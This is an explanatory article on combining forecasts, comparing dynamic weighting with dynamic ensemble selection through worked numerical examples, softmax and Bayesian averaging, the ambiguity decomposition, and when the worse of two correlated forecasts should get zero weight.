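# Dynamic weighting and dynamic ensemble selection in forecasting

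## How a pool of forecasts becomes one forecast

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of one quantity, such as next quarter's inflation or tomorrow's electricity demand, into a single forecast. The forecasts may come from statistical models, machine-learning models or people. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back to at least 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. By its count, nearly 14 per cent of the forecasting papers published in 2021 were about combination.

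The plainest method averages all the forecasts with equal weights, and the weights never change. Two other methods adapt the combination as conditions change. Dynamic weighting keeps every forecaster in play and recomputes how much each one counts. Dynamic ensemble selection chooses afresh, for each forecast, one forecaster or a few, and ignores the rest. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods*, a survey of ways to improve forecasts after the models have produced them, draw the line at aggregation. Both methods respond to changes in how well the models perform, but one assigns a weight to every candidate while the other takes a subset, sometimes a single model. (They add that the two can behave alike when a selector gives non-zero weight to several models.)

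The vocabulary varies between fields. In pattern recognition, where the task is to assign a case to a category, "dynamic classifier selection" means choosing one model and "dynamic ensemble selection" means choosing a subset. *Metacognitive Selective Ensemble for Mobile Systems* (2026) follows this usage. Jiang and colleagues use "dynamic ensemble selection" for both, which suits forecasting better because a selector that keeps three models on most days may keep only one on others.

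### The pool, the loss and the weights

The starting point is a pool, a fixed set of K forecasters that can each issue a forecast of the same quantity. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, for instance, use a pool of five: gradient boosting, a random forest, ridge regression, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. Write fₖ(t) for the forecast that forecaster k issues for time t, and wₖ(t) for the weight it receives. The combined forecast is the weighted sum

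ŷ(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) fₖ(t),

where the sum runs over all K forecasters. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the combined forecast always lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest forecast in the pool. The forecasters whose weight is above zero at a given time form the support. Under dynamic weighting the support is the whole pool. Under selection it is smaller, and its membership can change from one forecast to the next.

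The formula can combine forecasts from any kind of forecaster. *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) applies it to pretrained forecasting models, which learn from many series and then forecast a new one without further training. In *REATS* (2026), a language model generates the weights from a description of the series and the weights that worked best on similar series.

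Some older schemes allow negative weights or weights that don't add up to one. Weights that minimise the variance of the combined error can turn negative when the forecasters' errors are strongly correlated. One regression method from the 1980s includes a constant and lets the weights add up to any number. Wang and colleagues report an empirical comparison in which regressions with non-negative weights did better than the other regression methods and at least as well as the plain average.

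A loss function measures how bad a forecast turned out to be. The usual choice is the squared error, (y − ŷ)², where y is the value that occurred and ŷ is the forecast. Its average over a series of forecasts is the mean squared error. If running out of stock costs a shop more than overstocking, a loss that reflects this will generally lead to different weights than squared error would.

Suppose three forecasters have recent mean squared errors of 1, 2 and 4, and now forecast 10, 12 and 20. One natural rule weights each forecaster in inverse proportion to its error. The inverses are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 7/4. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the combined forecast is (4 × 10 + 2 × 12 + 1 × 20)/7 = 12. The plain average would be 14, and using only the first forecaster would give 10.

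A static rule fixes those weights once and applies them to every later forecast. A dynamic rule recomputes them over time or from case to case. Zhou and Lin vary the weights by case, dividing the space of inputs into eight regions and giving each region its own weight vector. A static blend is the special case in which all eight vectors are the same, so with perfect knowledge of the errors, the best regional blend can never do worse than the best static one. With only a few hundred observations, it can do worse, because each region's weights are estimated from only a fraction of the data.

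Selection can also be static. Tsymbal (2002), in *Dynamic Integration of Data Mining Methods in Knowledge Discovery Systems*, gives the example of picking the model with the best cross-validated accuracy (its accuracy on portions of the data held back from training) and using it for every later case. Most of what people call "model selection" in everyday forecasting is static.

### Scoring competence

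Building a dynamic rule requires deciding how to score each forecaster's competence, which forecasters to keep, and how to weight those kept. Method names often don't separate these decisions, which makes comparisons hard to interpret. For example, if a selector that scores forecasters on their last ten errors beats a weighting rule that scores them over five years, the reason may be the shorter scoring window rather than the use of selection.

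The most common score is the mean squared error over a recent window, such as the last 20 forecasts. Clemen and Winkler (1986) describe a trade-off in choosing the window's length. A longer window gives steadier weights if the process behind the errors stays the same, but if that process has changed, the older errors describe conditions that no longer hold. The score also lags behind current conditions when forecasting further ahead. For a forecast 24 hours ahead, the newest known error comes from a forecast issued a day ago. Cerqueira and Torgo (2023), in *Multi-output Ensembles for Multi-step Forecasting*, point out that most dynamic rules assume immediate feedback, and that it is unclear whether to apply them to longer horizons with separate weights for each step ahead or one set for all.

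A forgetting factor avoids the abrupt cutoff of a window by keeping every past error but giving older ones less weight. It multiplies an error that is s periods old by λ to the power s, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9, an error from ten periods back counts about 35 per cent as much as the newest. Wang and colleagues instead use a factor γ of at least 1, raised to a power that increases towards the present. Setting λ = 1/γ makes the two forms equivalent, since the common multiplier cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to one. Short windows and fast forgetting both make the weights noisier, and Wang and colleagues note that such schemes work quite poorly when the errors behave the same way throughout.

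Similar past cases can be more relevant than recent ones. A shop forecasting December sales, for example, may learn more from last December than from November. The region of competence is the set of past cases most similar to the present one, and each forecaster's score is its error on those cases alone. *Evaluating Competence Measures for Dynamic Regressor Selection* (Moura, Cavalcanti and Oliveira, 2019) uses the ten nearest neighbours of the present case and weights each in inverse proportion to its distance. With only two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. For a time series, a case can be the few values that precede a given moment, so the neighbours are earlier stretches that resemble the latest one.

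Once the region is chosen, there are still several ways to score a model's performance within it. Moura and colleagues compare eight. Six summarise the model's errors in the region, using measures such as the sum of squared errors, the largest error or the error on the single closest neighbour. Another measures only how much the model's predictions vary across the neighbours. The last compares the model's current forecast with the outcomes in the neighbouring cases, so it penalises a forecast that is far from those outcomes, regardless of the model's past accuracy.

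All of this depends on the neighbours being similar. *BPE* (2026) gives the standard warning that when each case has many features, distances no longer separate similar cases from dissimilar ones, and the supposed neighbours may be spurious. The choice of similarity measure also matters. Moreira, Jorge and colleagues (2009), in *Ensemble learning*, obtained better results with a measure that used the target values as well as the inputs.

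A fourth way to score a forecaster's competence is to predict it. In the Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble, which Cerqueira and Torgo describe, each forecaster has a companion model that learns to predict its error, and the predicted errors determine the weights. The weights can therefore adjust before a forecaster does badly, whereas weights based on a window of recent errors adjust only afterwards. However, the method requires a second model for every forecaster in the pool, and the errors those models learn from are noisy. A related method, FFORMA, trains boosted decision trees to turn features of a series directly into weights, without a separate score, as Jiang and colleagues explain.

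### Keeping and weighting

Jiang and colleagues observe that when a pool contains weak models, their errors persist in the combined forecast and make it less accurate, which is a reason to drop those models. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) objected to discarding the worse of two forecasts, because it "nearly always contains some useful independent information". It may draw on variables that the better forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the variables. They conceded that the second kind of difference does not always make the combination better than its best member.

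Dropping forecasters once, before forecasting begins, is static pruning rather than dynamic selection. Cerqueira and Torgo, for example, discard the worst quarter of their pool based on a validation period, then apply the dynamic rules they want to compare. Those rules may weight all the remaining forecasters or select among them.

Despite its name, "ensemble selection", the greedy procedure in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, produces a set of weights that stays the same from one forecast to the next. It adds one model at a time to an equally weighted blend, each time choosing the model that most reduces the validation loss, and it may add the same model more than once. If it picks model A three times and model B once, the result is a weighted average with 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B.

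The simplest choice is to weight the remaining forecasters equally. Inverse-error weights favor the more accurate forecasters, and raising the errors to a higher power before inverting them favors those forecasters more strongly. In the three-forecaster example, a power of 0 gives equal weights and a forecast of 14, a power of 1 gives 12, and a power of 2 gives weights of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21 and a forecast of 10.86. Weights can also depend on rank alone, which limits the effect of a single unusually large error. With weights proportional to 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for first, second and third place, the forecast in the example is 12.36.

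None of these rules accounts for whether the forecasters tend to err together. In principle they should, since two forecasters that make the same mistakes add little to each other. The variance-minimising weights use the correlations between all the forecasters' errors, and they reduce to inverse-error weights when every correlation is zero. Bates and Granger nevertheless suggested leaving the correlations out, because short records give poor estimates of them. Wang and colleagues describe two larger follow-up studies, from 1974 and 1983, in which combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that included them.

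### The three classic rules

Dynamic weighting descends directly from the work of Bates and Granger, who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers using weights based on past errors. They found that the combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either original. The weighting formulas they tried already included a window of recent errors and a discount on older ones.

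Selection by local competence came from classification. In 1996, Merz estimated each classifier's accuracy near a new case from its errors on cases with similar predictions. Puuronen, Terziyan and Tsymbal built a fuller procedure in 1999, which Tsymbal's thesis explains. In the first phase, cross-validation records where in the data each classifier makes errors. The test cases must be held back from training because some classifiers make no errors on the cases they have learned from. In the second phase, the procedure finds the nearest neighbours of a new case and estimates each classifier's local error from the record. Tsymbal then offers three ways to use the estimates: take the best classifier, let all of them vote with weights based on local accuracy, or discard the locally poor ones and let the rest vote.

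Categories cannot be averaged, hence the voting. Rooney, Patterson and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Integration of Regression Models*, carried the three rules over to numerical prediction, where a weighted mean takes the place of the vote:

- **Dynamic Selection** uses the one forecaster with the lowest local error.
- **Dynamic Weighting** uses all of them, with more weight on those with lower local error.
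- **Dynamic Weighting with Selection** first drops every forecaster whose error lies in the upper half of the error range, then weights the others as before.

The third rule is a hybrid that selects forecasters and then weights them. It sets the cut-off at the midpoint of the range of errors, so the number of forecasters it keeps varies. In the example the errors run from 1 to 4 and the midpoint is 2.5, which keeps the first two forecasters. A single very large error can raise the cut-off enough to keep other poor forecasters. If the third forecaster's error were 100, the midpoint would be 50.5, and a second forecaster with an error of 50 would also be kept.

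Moura and colleagues print the cut-off as half the width of the range, which is 1.5 in the example and would leave only the first forecaster. That cannot be the general rule, because errors of 10, 11 and 12 would give a cut-off of 1 and eliminate the whole pool. Tsymbal describes the rule in words as the upper half of the interval, which suggests that the cut-off is the midpoint.

| Rule | Weights | Combined forecast |
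|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Selection | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| Dynamic Weighting with Selection, inverse-error weights | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 10.67 |
| Best two, equal weights | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 11 |
| Dynamic Weighting, inverse-error weights | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | 12 |
| Plain average | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 14 |

These figures depend on the exact weighting formula. Moura and colleagues' version takes the square root of the error before inverting it, which makes the weights more equal. Dynamic Weighting would then give 12.91 instead of 12, and the hybrid would give 10.83 instead of 10.67.

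The third forecaster accounts for the entire gap between 10.67 and 12. It has only a seventh of the weight, but its forecast of 20 is 9.33 above the blend of the other two, and a seventh of 9.33 is 1.33. A forecaster with a small weight can therefore still have a large influence on the combined forecast. Whether to keep a weak forecaster matters most when it disagrees sharply with the others, because its forecast may then be badly wrong or may be the only one that reflects a change.

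Suppose that a month later the first forecaster's error has risen from 1 to 4, while the other two errors and all three forecasts are unchanged. A static rule with the old weights still gives 12. Dynamic Weighting recomputes the weights as 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and gives 13.5. Dynamic Selection switches from the first forecaster to the second, so its forecast moves from 10 to 12. The hybrid's midpoint is now 3, and only the second forecaster has an error below 3, so the hybrid also gives 12.

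## When selection and weighting give the same forecast

Jiang and colleagues say that a selector keeping several models can behave like dynamic weighting. In one sense this is true by definition, because every selection rule is a weight vector with zeros for the forecasters it leaves out. Picking the second of three forecasters is the vector (0, 1, 0), and averaging the best two is (1/2, 1/2, 0). But the two methods can still produce different forecasts. In the three-forecaster example, the hybrid rule gives weight to two forecasters and produces 10.67, while Dynamic Weighting produces 12 from the same errors.

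The two forecasts are certain to match if the selector keeps every forecaster and uses the same weight formula, because it is then identical to dynamic weighting. A rule that keeps the best m forecasters out of K keeps them all only when m equals K. Dynamic Weighting with Selection almost never keeps them all, because the worst forecaster's error is above the midpoint cut-off unless all the errors are equal. If they are equal, so are the weights, and both rules reduce to the plain average.

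### What dropping a forecaster changes

When a selector does drop a forecaster, how much the forecast changes depends on how the selector redistributes the freed weight. The simplest method is to rescale the remaining weights in proportion. The hybrid that Moura and colleagues describe does this by applying the same inverse-error formula to the forecasters it keeps. In the example, weights of 4/7 and 2/7 become 2/3 and 1/3, so their ratio is still two to one.

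Let d be the total weight that full weighting would give to the dropped forecasters. Let A be the weighted average forecast of those kept, and B the weighted average forecast of those dropped. Full weighting gives

ŷ = (1 − d)A + dB,

and the selector gives A. Subtracting one from the other leaves

ŷ − A = d(B − A).

The two forecasts therefore differ by the dropped weight times the gap between the weighted average forecasts of the dropped and kept forecasters. In the example, d = 1/7, A = 10.67 and B = 20, so the hybrid and Dynamic Weighting forecasts differ by 1.33. The formula also applies when only one forecaster is kept. Keeping only the first drops 3/7 of the weight, and the other two have a weighted average forecast of 14.67. The gap is 4.67, and 3/7 of that is 2, which is the difference between the first forecaster's 10 and Dynamic Weighting's 12.

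Selection and weighting give the same forecast if the dropped forecasters had no weight, or if their weighted average forecast matches that of the forecasters kept. So dropping a forecaster with a large weight changes nothing if its forecast matches the weighted average of the rest. The two methods differ by at most the dropped weight multiplied by the range of forecasts in the pool. If the dropped forecasters hold 1 per cent of the weight and the forecasts span 10 units, the difference is at most 0.1.

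Some selectors also change the relative weights of the forecasters they keep. In the example, equal weights on the best two give 11. Dropping the third forecaster lowers the forecast from 12 to 10.67, and equalizing the weights of the other two raises it by 0.33. Relative weights based on error correlations usually change too, because removing one forecaster changes how well the others complement each other.

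### From averaging to picking by degrees

The softmax connects weighting and selection through a single setting. It gives forecaster k the weight

wₖ = exp(−ηLₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−ηLⱼ),

where Lₖ is the forecaster's loss and η is the learning rate. With losses of 1, 2 and 4 and the same three forecasts, the results are:

| Learning rate | Weights | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 14 |
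| 0.1 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 | 13.48 |
| 1 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 | 10.87 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 10.01 |
| Unlimited | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |

*From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) describes both extremes of the softmax learning rate. At a rate of zero, the losses don't affect the weights. As the rate grows without limit, the softmax becomes Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the forecaster with the smallest total loss so far, splitting it equally if several are tied.

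At any finite learning rate, every weight is above zero, so by the definition of support the softmax is always dynamic weighting. But at a learning rate of 5, the third forecaster's weight is about three in ten million, and the combined forecast is almost the same as the leading forecaster's.

With the same learning rate η, the rule can also resemble selection on days when one forecaster is clearly ahead and a plain average on days when none is. The ratio between two forecasters' weights is the exponential of η times the gap between their losses. With η = 5 and a gap of 1, the better forecaster gets about 148 times the weight of the other. With a gap of 0.02, the weights are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent.

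The weights can also concentrate on one forecaster as the record grows. Hedge, the family of softmax rules that Ballarin and colleagues study, uses each forecaster's total loss over all past rounds. If one forecaster's loss is 0.1 lower than its rival's in each round and the learning rate stays at 1, its weight is 2.7 times its rival's after 10 rounds and about 22,000 times after 100. Some versions of Hedge lower the learning rate in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. This slows the concentration but doesn't stop it, because the gap in total loss grows faster than the learning rate falls.

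### Bayesian averaging that turns into selection

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability, given the data so far, that it generated them. If all models start equally probable, the weights are a softmax with a learning rate of 1, where each model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed data. These losses add up over time, so the weights concentrate just as they do in Hedge.

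Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2023), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, trace the problem to Bayesian model averaging's assumption that exactly one model in the pool is true. As data accumulate, the weights collapse onto a single model in all but a few special cases, so averaging becomes model selection. When every model is wrong, this can happen even though several predict about equally well, and a new sample from the same source may then put the weight on a completely different model.

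The collapse isn't specific to Bayesian weights. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, explains that all weights of this exponential form tend towards the single best model, even when a mixture would predict better. The reason lies in what such weights minimise, which is the sum of two terms:

- a penalty for moving away from the starting weights
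- the weighted average of the models' individual losses

The weighted average of the models' cumulative losses is lowest when all the weight is on the best model. This average grows with every observation, while the penalty for putting all the weight on one model stays the same, so the average eventually outweighs the penalty.

Suppose one forecaster is always 1 too low and another is always 1.1 too high. Their squared errors are 1 and 1.21. With a learning rate of 1, the first forecaster has about 36,000 times the weight of the second after 50 rounds, and the combined forecast is almost exactly 1 too low. A fixed blend with 52.4 per cent on the first and 47.6 per cent on the second would have almost no error.

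Stacking avoids this by choosing the weights that minimise the loss of the blend on data held back from training, so it can settle on a mixture however long the record is. Vassend finds that it can perform poorly on short records. Vassend's method keeps a penalty for moving away from the starting weights but replaces the average of the individual losses with the loss of the blend.

Jiang and colleagues class Bayesian model averaging as a variant of dynamic ensemble selection when the weights are recomputed over time. This fairly describes the forecasts once nearly all the weight is on one model, although the other weights are never exactly zero. A forgetting factor can prevent this concentration by discounting past performance. Suppose one of two forecasters does better by 0.1 per round and the forgetting factor is 0.9. The discounted sum of the differences then levels off at 0.1/(1 − 0.9)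 = 1, and with a learning rate of 1 the weights level off at about 73 and 27 per cent.

### Selecting and averaging in layers

Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection*, treat selection and weighting as two uses of the same scores. They score each forecaster's probability distribution once the outcome is known, for example by the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. They then add up each forecaster's scores, using a forgetting factor to discount older ones. Applying a softmax to the totals gives a weighted mixture, while applying an argmax gives selection, because it puts all the weight on the forecaster with the highest total. Since both methods use the same totals, any difference between their forecasts comes only from this last step.

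The one-layer softmax version is an existing method called dynamic model averaging. It is usually run as an update that multiplies each weight by the probability the forecaster gave to the latest outcome, rescales the weights, raises them to the power of the forgetting factor and rescales again. Raising weights to a power below 1 makes them more equal, so a small forgetting factor both shortens the memory and lowers the effective learning rate. As the factor approaches zero, the weights approach equality, while an argmax with the same factor picks whichever forecaster did best in the latest round.

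An extreme outcome can make a forecaster's weight so small that the computer stores it as zero. Each new weight is a multiple of the old one, so it would then stay at zero. Some implementations prevent this by adding a tiny constant, such as 10⁻²⁰ in Bernaciak and Griffin's simulation. Selection by argmax doesn't have this problem because it keeps a score for every forecaster, including those not selected.

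The framework also handles the choice of forgetting factor, using two layers. The first applies the softmax or argmax with each of several forgetting factors, producing one combined forecaster per factor. The second scores these forecasters on past performance, then averages them or selects one.

| First layer | Second layer | Forecasters in the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | The whole pool |
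| Average | Select | The whole pool, weighted with one forgetting factor |
| Select | Average | Every forecaster that some forgetting factor picks |
| Select | Select | One |

Selecting first and averaging second is a hybrid of selection and weighting. Suppose a forgetting factor of 0.9 selects the first forecaster, which forecasts 10, and a factor of 0.5 selects the second, which forecasts 12. If the averaging step gives these choices weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the final forecast has a mean of 10.8. If both factors select the same forecaster, the result is pure selection. Each factor selects only one forecaster, so in Bernaciak and Griffin's simulation, which has 20 forecasters and 12 forgetting factors, at most 12 forecasters can receive any weight.

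The order of the layers matters because selecting after averaging only chooses between different sets of weights on the whole pool, so no forecaster drops out. Adding more layers eventually makes little difference. The process settles on one forecaster if every layer uses an argmax, or on a fixed blend for that moment if every layer uses a softmax.

### Choosing the same forecaster more than once

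Greedy ensemble selection, which builds a blend by repeatedly adding the model that leaves the lowest validation loss, arrives at weights without a weight formula. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, designed it for libraries of thousands of models. In the version in *Test-Time Efficient Pretrained Model Portfolios for Time Series Forecasting*, the weights after step j are

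w(j) = [(j − 1) w(j − 1) + e] / j,

where e is a vector with a 1 for the chosen model and 0 for the rest. A model's weight is therefore the share of steps in which the procedure chose it.

Suppose the forecasts are 10, 12 and 20, and the single validation outcome is 10.6. The procedure first picks the first forecaster, because 10 is closest. Adding the second forecaster gives an average of 11, which is closer than 10. Adding the first forecaster again gives 32/3, or about 10.67, which is closer still. After three steps the weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the same as those of the hybrid rule in the earlier example, although the procedure reached them without inverting individual errors.

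The procedure both selects models and weights them, and the number of steps limits how fine the weights can be. The pretrained portfolios use 100 steps, so every weight is a multiple of 0.01 and a model must be chosen in at least one step to be included. The portfolios contain six or seven models, but the final ensemble uses only about 2.5 of them on average.

This procedure scores each model by its effect on the blend, unlike a softmax of individual losses. A model with a poor record can be chosen because its errors offset those of the models already in the blend. However, each step must add a model, even when every possible addition makes the blend worse. In the illustration, the best fourth step moves the forecast from 10.67 to 10.5, slightly further from 10.6.

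### When two forecasters swap places

Selection and weighting can also react very differently to a small change in the errors. Suppose the first two forecasters have errors of 1.00 and 1.01 and the third has an error of 4. Dynamic Selection picks the first and forecasts 10. If the first two errors then swap, it picks the second and forecasts 12. The forecast from inverse-error weighting moves only from 12.00 to 12.01.

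Jiang and colleagues warn of this instability when several models perform similarly, and Ballarin and colleagues note that Follow-the-Leader overreacts to short-term fluctuations. A difference of 0.01 in a recent error is usually noise, so a jump of 2 in the forecast reflects no real change in what is known about the outcome. Moving quickly can help if the errors have changed because conditions have changed, but a near-tie gives little evidence of that.

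Softmax weights change without a jump, though a high learning rate can make the change almost as abrupt. The same swap moves the forecast by 0.01 at a learning rate of 1, 0.05 at a rate of 5, and 1.97 at a rate of 500.

The hybrid rule's forecast changes smoothly in this swap because the rule keeps both of the leading forecasters. The forecast jumps when a forecaster crosses the cut-off. For example, if the first and third errors are 1 and 4, the cut-off is 2.5. When the second forecaster's error rises from just below 2.5 to just above it, its weight falls from 2/7 to zero and the combined forecast falls from 10.57 to 10. The size of the jump is the dropped weight, 2/7, times the gap of 2 between the two forecasters' forecasts.

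*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) describes the same contrast for a sequence of regression models of increasing size. Selecting the best model gives each successive model's change to the prediction a weight of one or zero, and a small change in the data can switch a weight from one to the other. Bayesian averaging replaces each weight with its average over many slightly perturbed selections, which smooths the jump. Stacking instead shrinks the weights towards zero. Both methods reduce the variance that comes from relying on one selected model.

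### Picking at random and averaging

A selector could also choose at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. In the running example, it would pick the first forecaster with probability 4/7, the second with probability 2/7 and the third with probability 1/7. Its average forecast would be 12, the same as Dynamic Weighting's. But each day it would forecast 10, 12 or 20, so its errors would be larger on average.

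Suppose the outcome is 11. The weighted forecast of 12 has a squared error of 1. The three individual forecasts have squared errors of 1, 1 and 81, so the random selector's expected squared error is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 81)/7 = 12.43.

The difference comes from the spread of the forecasts, by an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, introduced for averages of neural networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof for any weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Write each forecaster's error as

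y − fₖ = (y − ŷ) − (fₖ − ŷ).

Squaring both sides, multiplying by wₖ and adding over all forecasters gives

Σₖ wₖ(y − fₖ)² = (y − ŷ)² − 2(y − ŷ) Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − ŷ) + Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − ŷ)².

The middle term is zero, because ŷ is the weighted average of the forecasts and the weighted deviations from it cancel out. Rearranging leaves

(y − ŷ)² = Σₖ wₖ(y − fₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − ŷ)².

The squared error of the combination equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors minus the spread of the forecasts. In the example, the spread is (4 × 4 + 2 × 0 + 64)/7 = 11.43, so the combination's squared error is 12.43 − 11.43 = 1.

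The spread can't be negative, so under squared error a weighted combination is never worse than picking at random with the same probabilities. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) points out that if two combinations have the same average individual error, the one with more spread is more accurate. The guarantee is relative to the average member, so the best member can still be more accurate than the combination. If the outcome had been 10, the first forecaster would have been exactly right, while the combination would have had a squared error of 4.

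Similar guarantees hold for other losses. Ballarin and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that for any convex loss, the loss of the combined forecast is at most the weighted average of the individual losses. Under absolute error, the combination in the example is off by 1, and the random selector is off by 2.14 on average. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies AI forecasts of yes-or-no questions, cites an extension of the identity to a wider family of losses that includes the logarithmic score.

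The guarantee fails for classification when the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that a weighted vote can then have a lower or higher loss than its members have on average. For example, if two of three equally weighted classifiers are wrong, the vote has a loss of 1, while the average individual loss is 2/3. Results from classification therefore don't automatically apply to numerical forecasts.

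### Accuracy, spread and the case for dropping a forecaster

The identity also helps explain why the collapse onto one model can be harmful. A softmax weights forecasters by their individual losses, which make up only the first term, and ignores the spread among their forecasts. Selection by individual accuracy also ignores spread, even though dropping a forecaster changes both terms.

| Outcome | Rule | Average individual error | Spread | Squared error |
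|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Dynamic Weighting | 12.43 | 11.43 | 1.00 |
| 11 | Hybrid | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 13 | Dynamic Weighting | 12.43 | 11.43 | 1.00 |
| 13 | Hybrid | 6.33 | 0.89 | 5.44 |

When the outcome is 11, dropping the third forecaster lowers the average individual error by more than it lowers the spread, so the hybrid is more accurate. When the outcome is 13, the loss of spread is larger, so the hybrid is less accurate. The break-even outcome is 11.33, halfway between the two combined forecasts. The spread depends only on the forecasts and weights, so it is the same for both outcomes and a forecaster can calculate it in advance. However, it measures only how much the forecasts differ, not which are closer to the outcome.

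In *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, Kim, Ray and Reich (2024) measure a model's importance by how much accuracy changes when they remove it from an equally weighted ensemble. In the running example, removing the third forecaster moves the plain average from 14 to 11. This lowers the squared error from 9 to 0 if the outcome is 11, but raises it from 1 to 4 if the outcome is 13.

For squared error, Kim and colleagues split a model's expected importance into its own accuracy, the accuracy of the other models, and how the models' errors are related. A model is more valuable when its errors have the opposite sign to the other models' errors, and when the other models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Ranking models by individual error doesn't account for either effect.

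In late November 2021, three models in an ensemble forecast COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts four weeks ahead. Their weighted interval scores were 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4, where lower is better. A selector that ranked them by accuracy would have dropped the third. But most models in the full ensemble predicted too few deaths, and the third was the only one that predicted too many. It partly offset the others' shared bias, so it contributed more to the ensemble than either of the two more accurate models.

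## What theory says about picking one forecaster or spreading weight

The least accurate COVID-19 model in Massachusetts was useful because its errors offset those of the other models. A short calculation for two forecasts gives the error correlation above which the worse one stops being useful.

### When the worse forecast should get no weight

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, with s₁ the smaller, and let r be the correlation between the errors. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

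V(w) = w²s₁² + (1 − w)²s₂² + 2w(1 − w)r s₁s₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the variance-minimising weights:

w* = (s₂² − r s₁s₂)/D and 1 − w* = (s₁² − r s₁s₂)/D, where D = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂.

D is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the forecasts are identical. The second weight therefore has the same sign as s₁ − r s₂, which is positive only when r is below s₁/s₂. V is a U-shaped curve in w, so if negative weights are not allowed, the worse forecast should get no weight exactly when r is at least s₁/s₂.

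With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the cut-off is a correlation of 0.5:

| Correlation | Best non-negative weights | Error variance | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

At the cut-off, the second forecast's error equals the first's plus unrelated noise, as if the second forecaster had copied the first and added random mistakes. Mixing in the second forecast then only adds noise. When the two forecasts are equally accurate, the cut-off is a correlation of 1, so some mixing helps whenever the correlation is below 1. If the standard deviation of the second forecast's error is 10 per cent larger than the first's, the cut-off is 0.91.

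For a larger pool, Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, give the general formula, w = Σ⁻¹**1**/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**), where Σ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones. These weights add up to one but can be negative. If the weights must be non-negative, the two-forecast test extends to every forecaster left out. The covariance between its error and the combined error must be at least the variance of the combined error, because otherwise giving that forecaster a small weight would lower the variance.

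Banning negative weights can therefore turn a weighting formula into a way of selecting forecasts. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that researchers discuss how to choose a constraint far less than how to estimate weights, and that practitioners generally don't know whether a constraint will leave only a few forecasts in use.

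Negative weights can, in principle, reduce the variance of the combined forecast's error. At a correlation of 0.8 in the example, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 reduce it from 1 to 0.8, because subtracting part of the second forecast cancels some of the error the two share. But Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show that the region where negative weights are optimal is unstable. A small error in the estimated correlation can change the weights and the forecast considerably.

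Suppose two forecasts are 10 and 12, and their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the optimal weights are 1.375 and −0.375, which give a combined forecast of 9.25. At 0.97, the weights are 1.88 and −0.88, and the combined forecast is 8.24. If the weights must be non-negative, using the first forecast alone is optimal at both correlations.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

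The calculation so far treats the variances and the correlation as known, but in practice a forecaster must estimate them from past errors. If the chosen weight is w instead of w*, the variance rises by (w − w*)²D.

D has two opposite effects on the squared error added by a mistake in the weight. When the forecasts are highly correlated, D is small, so a given mistake adds little error. But the past errors then contain little information about the right weight, so the mistake is likely to be larger. With T past forecasts, a least-squares estimate of the weight has a variance of about V(w*)/(TD). Multiplying by D gives an expected added squared error of about V(w*)/T, whatever the correlation.

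Estimating the K − 1 free weights for K forecasters raises the variance of the forecast error by a proportion of about (K − 1)/T, where T is the number of past observations. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, use this as the best case for estimated weights. Estimation is worthwhile only if the optimal weights would reduce the error variance by a larger proportion.

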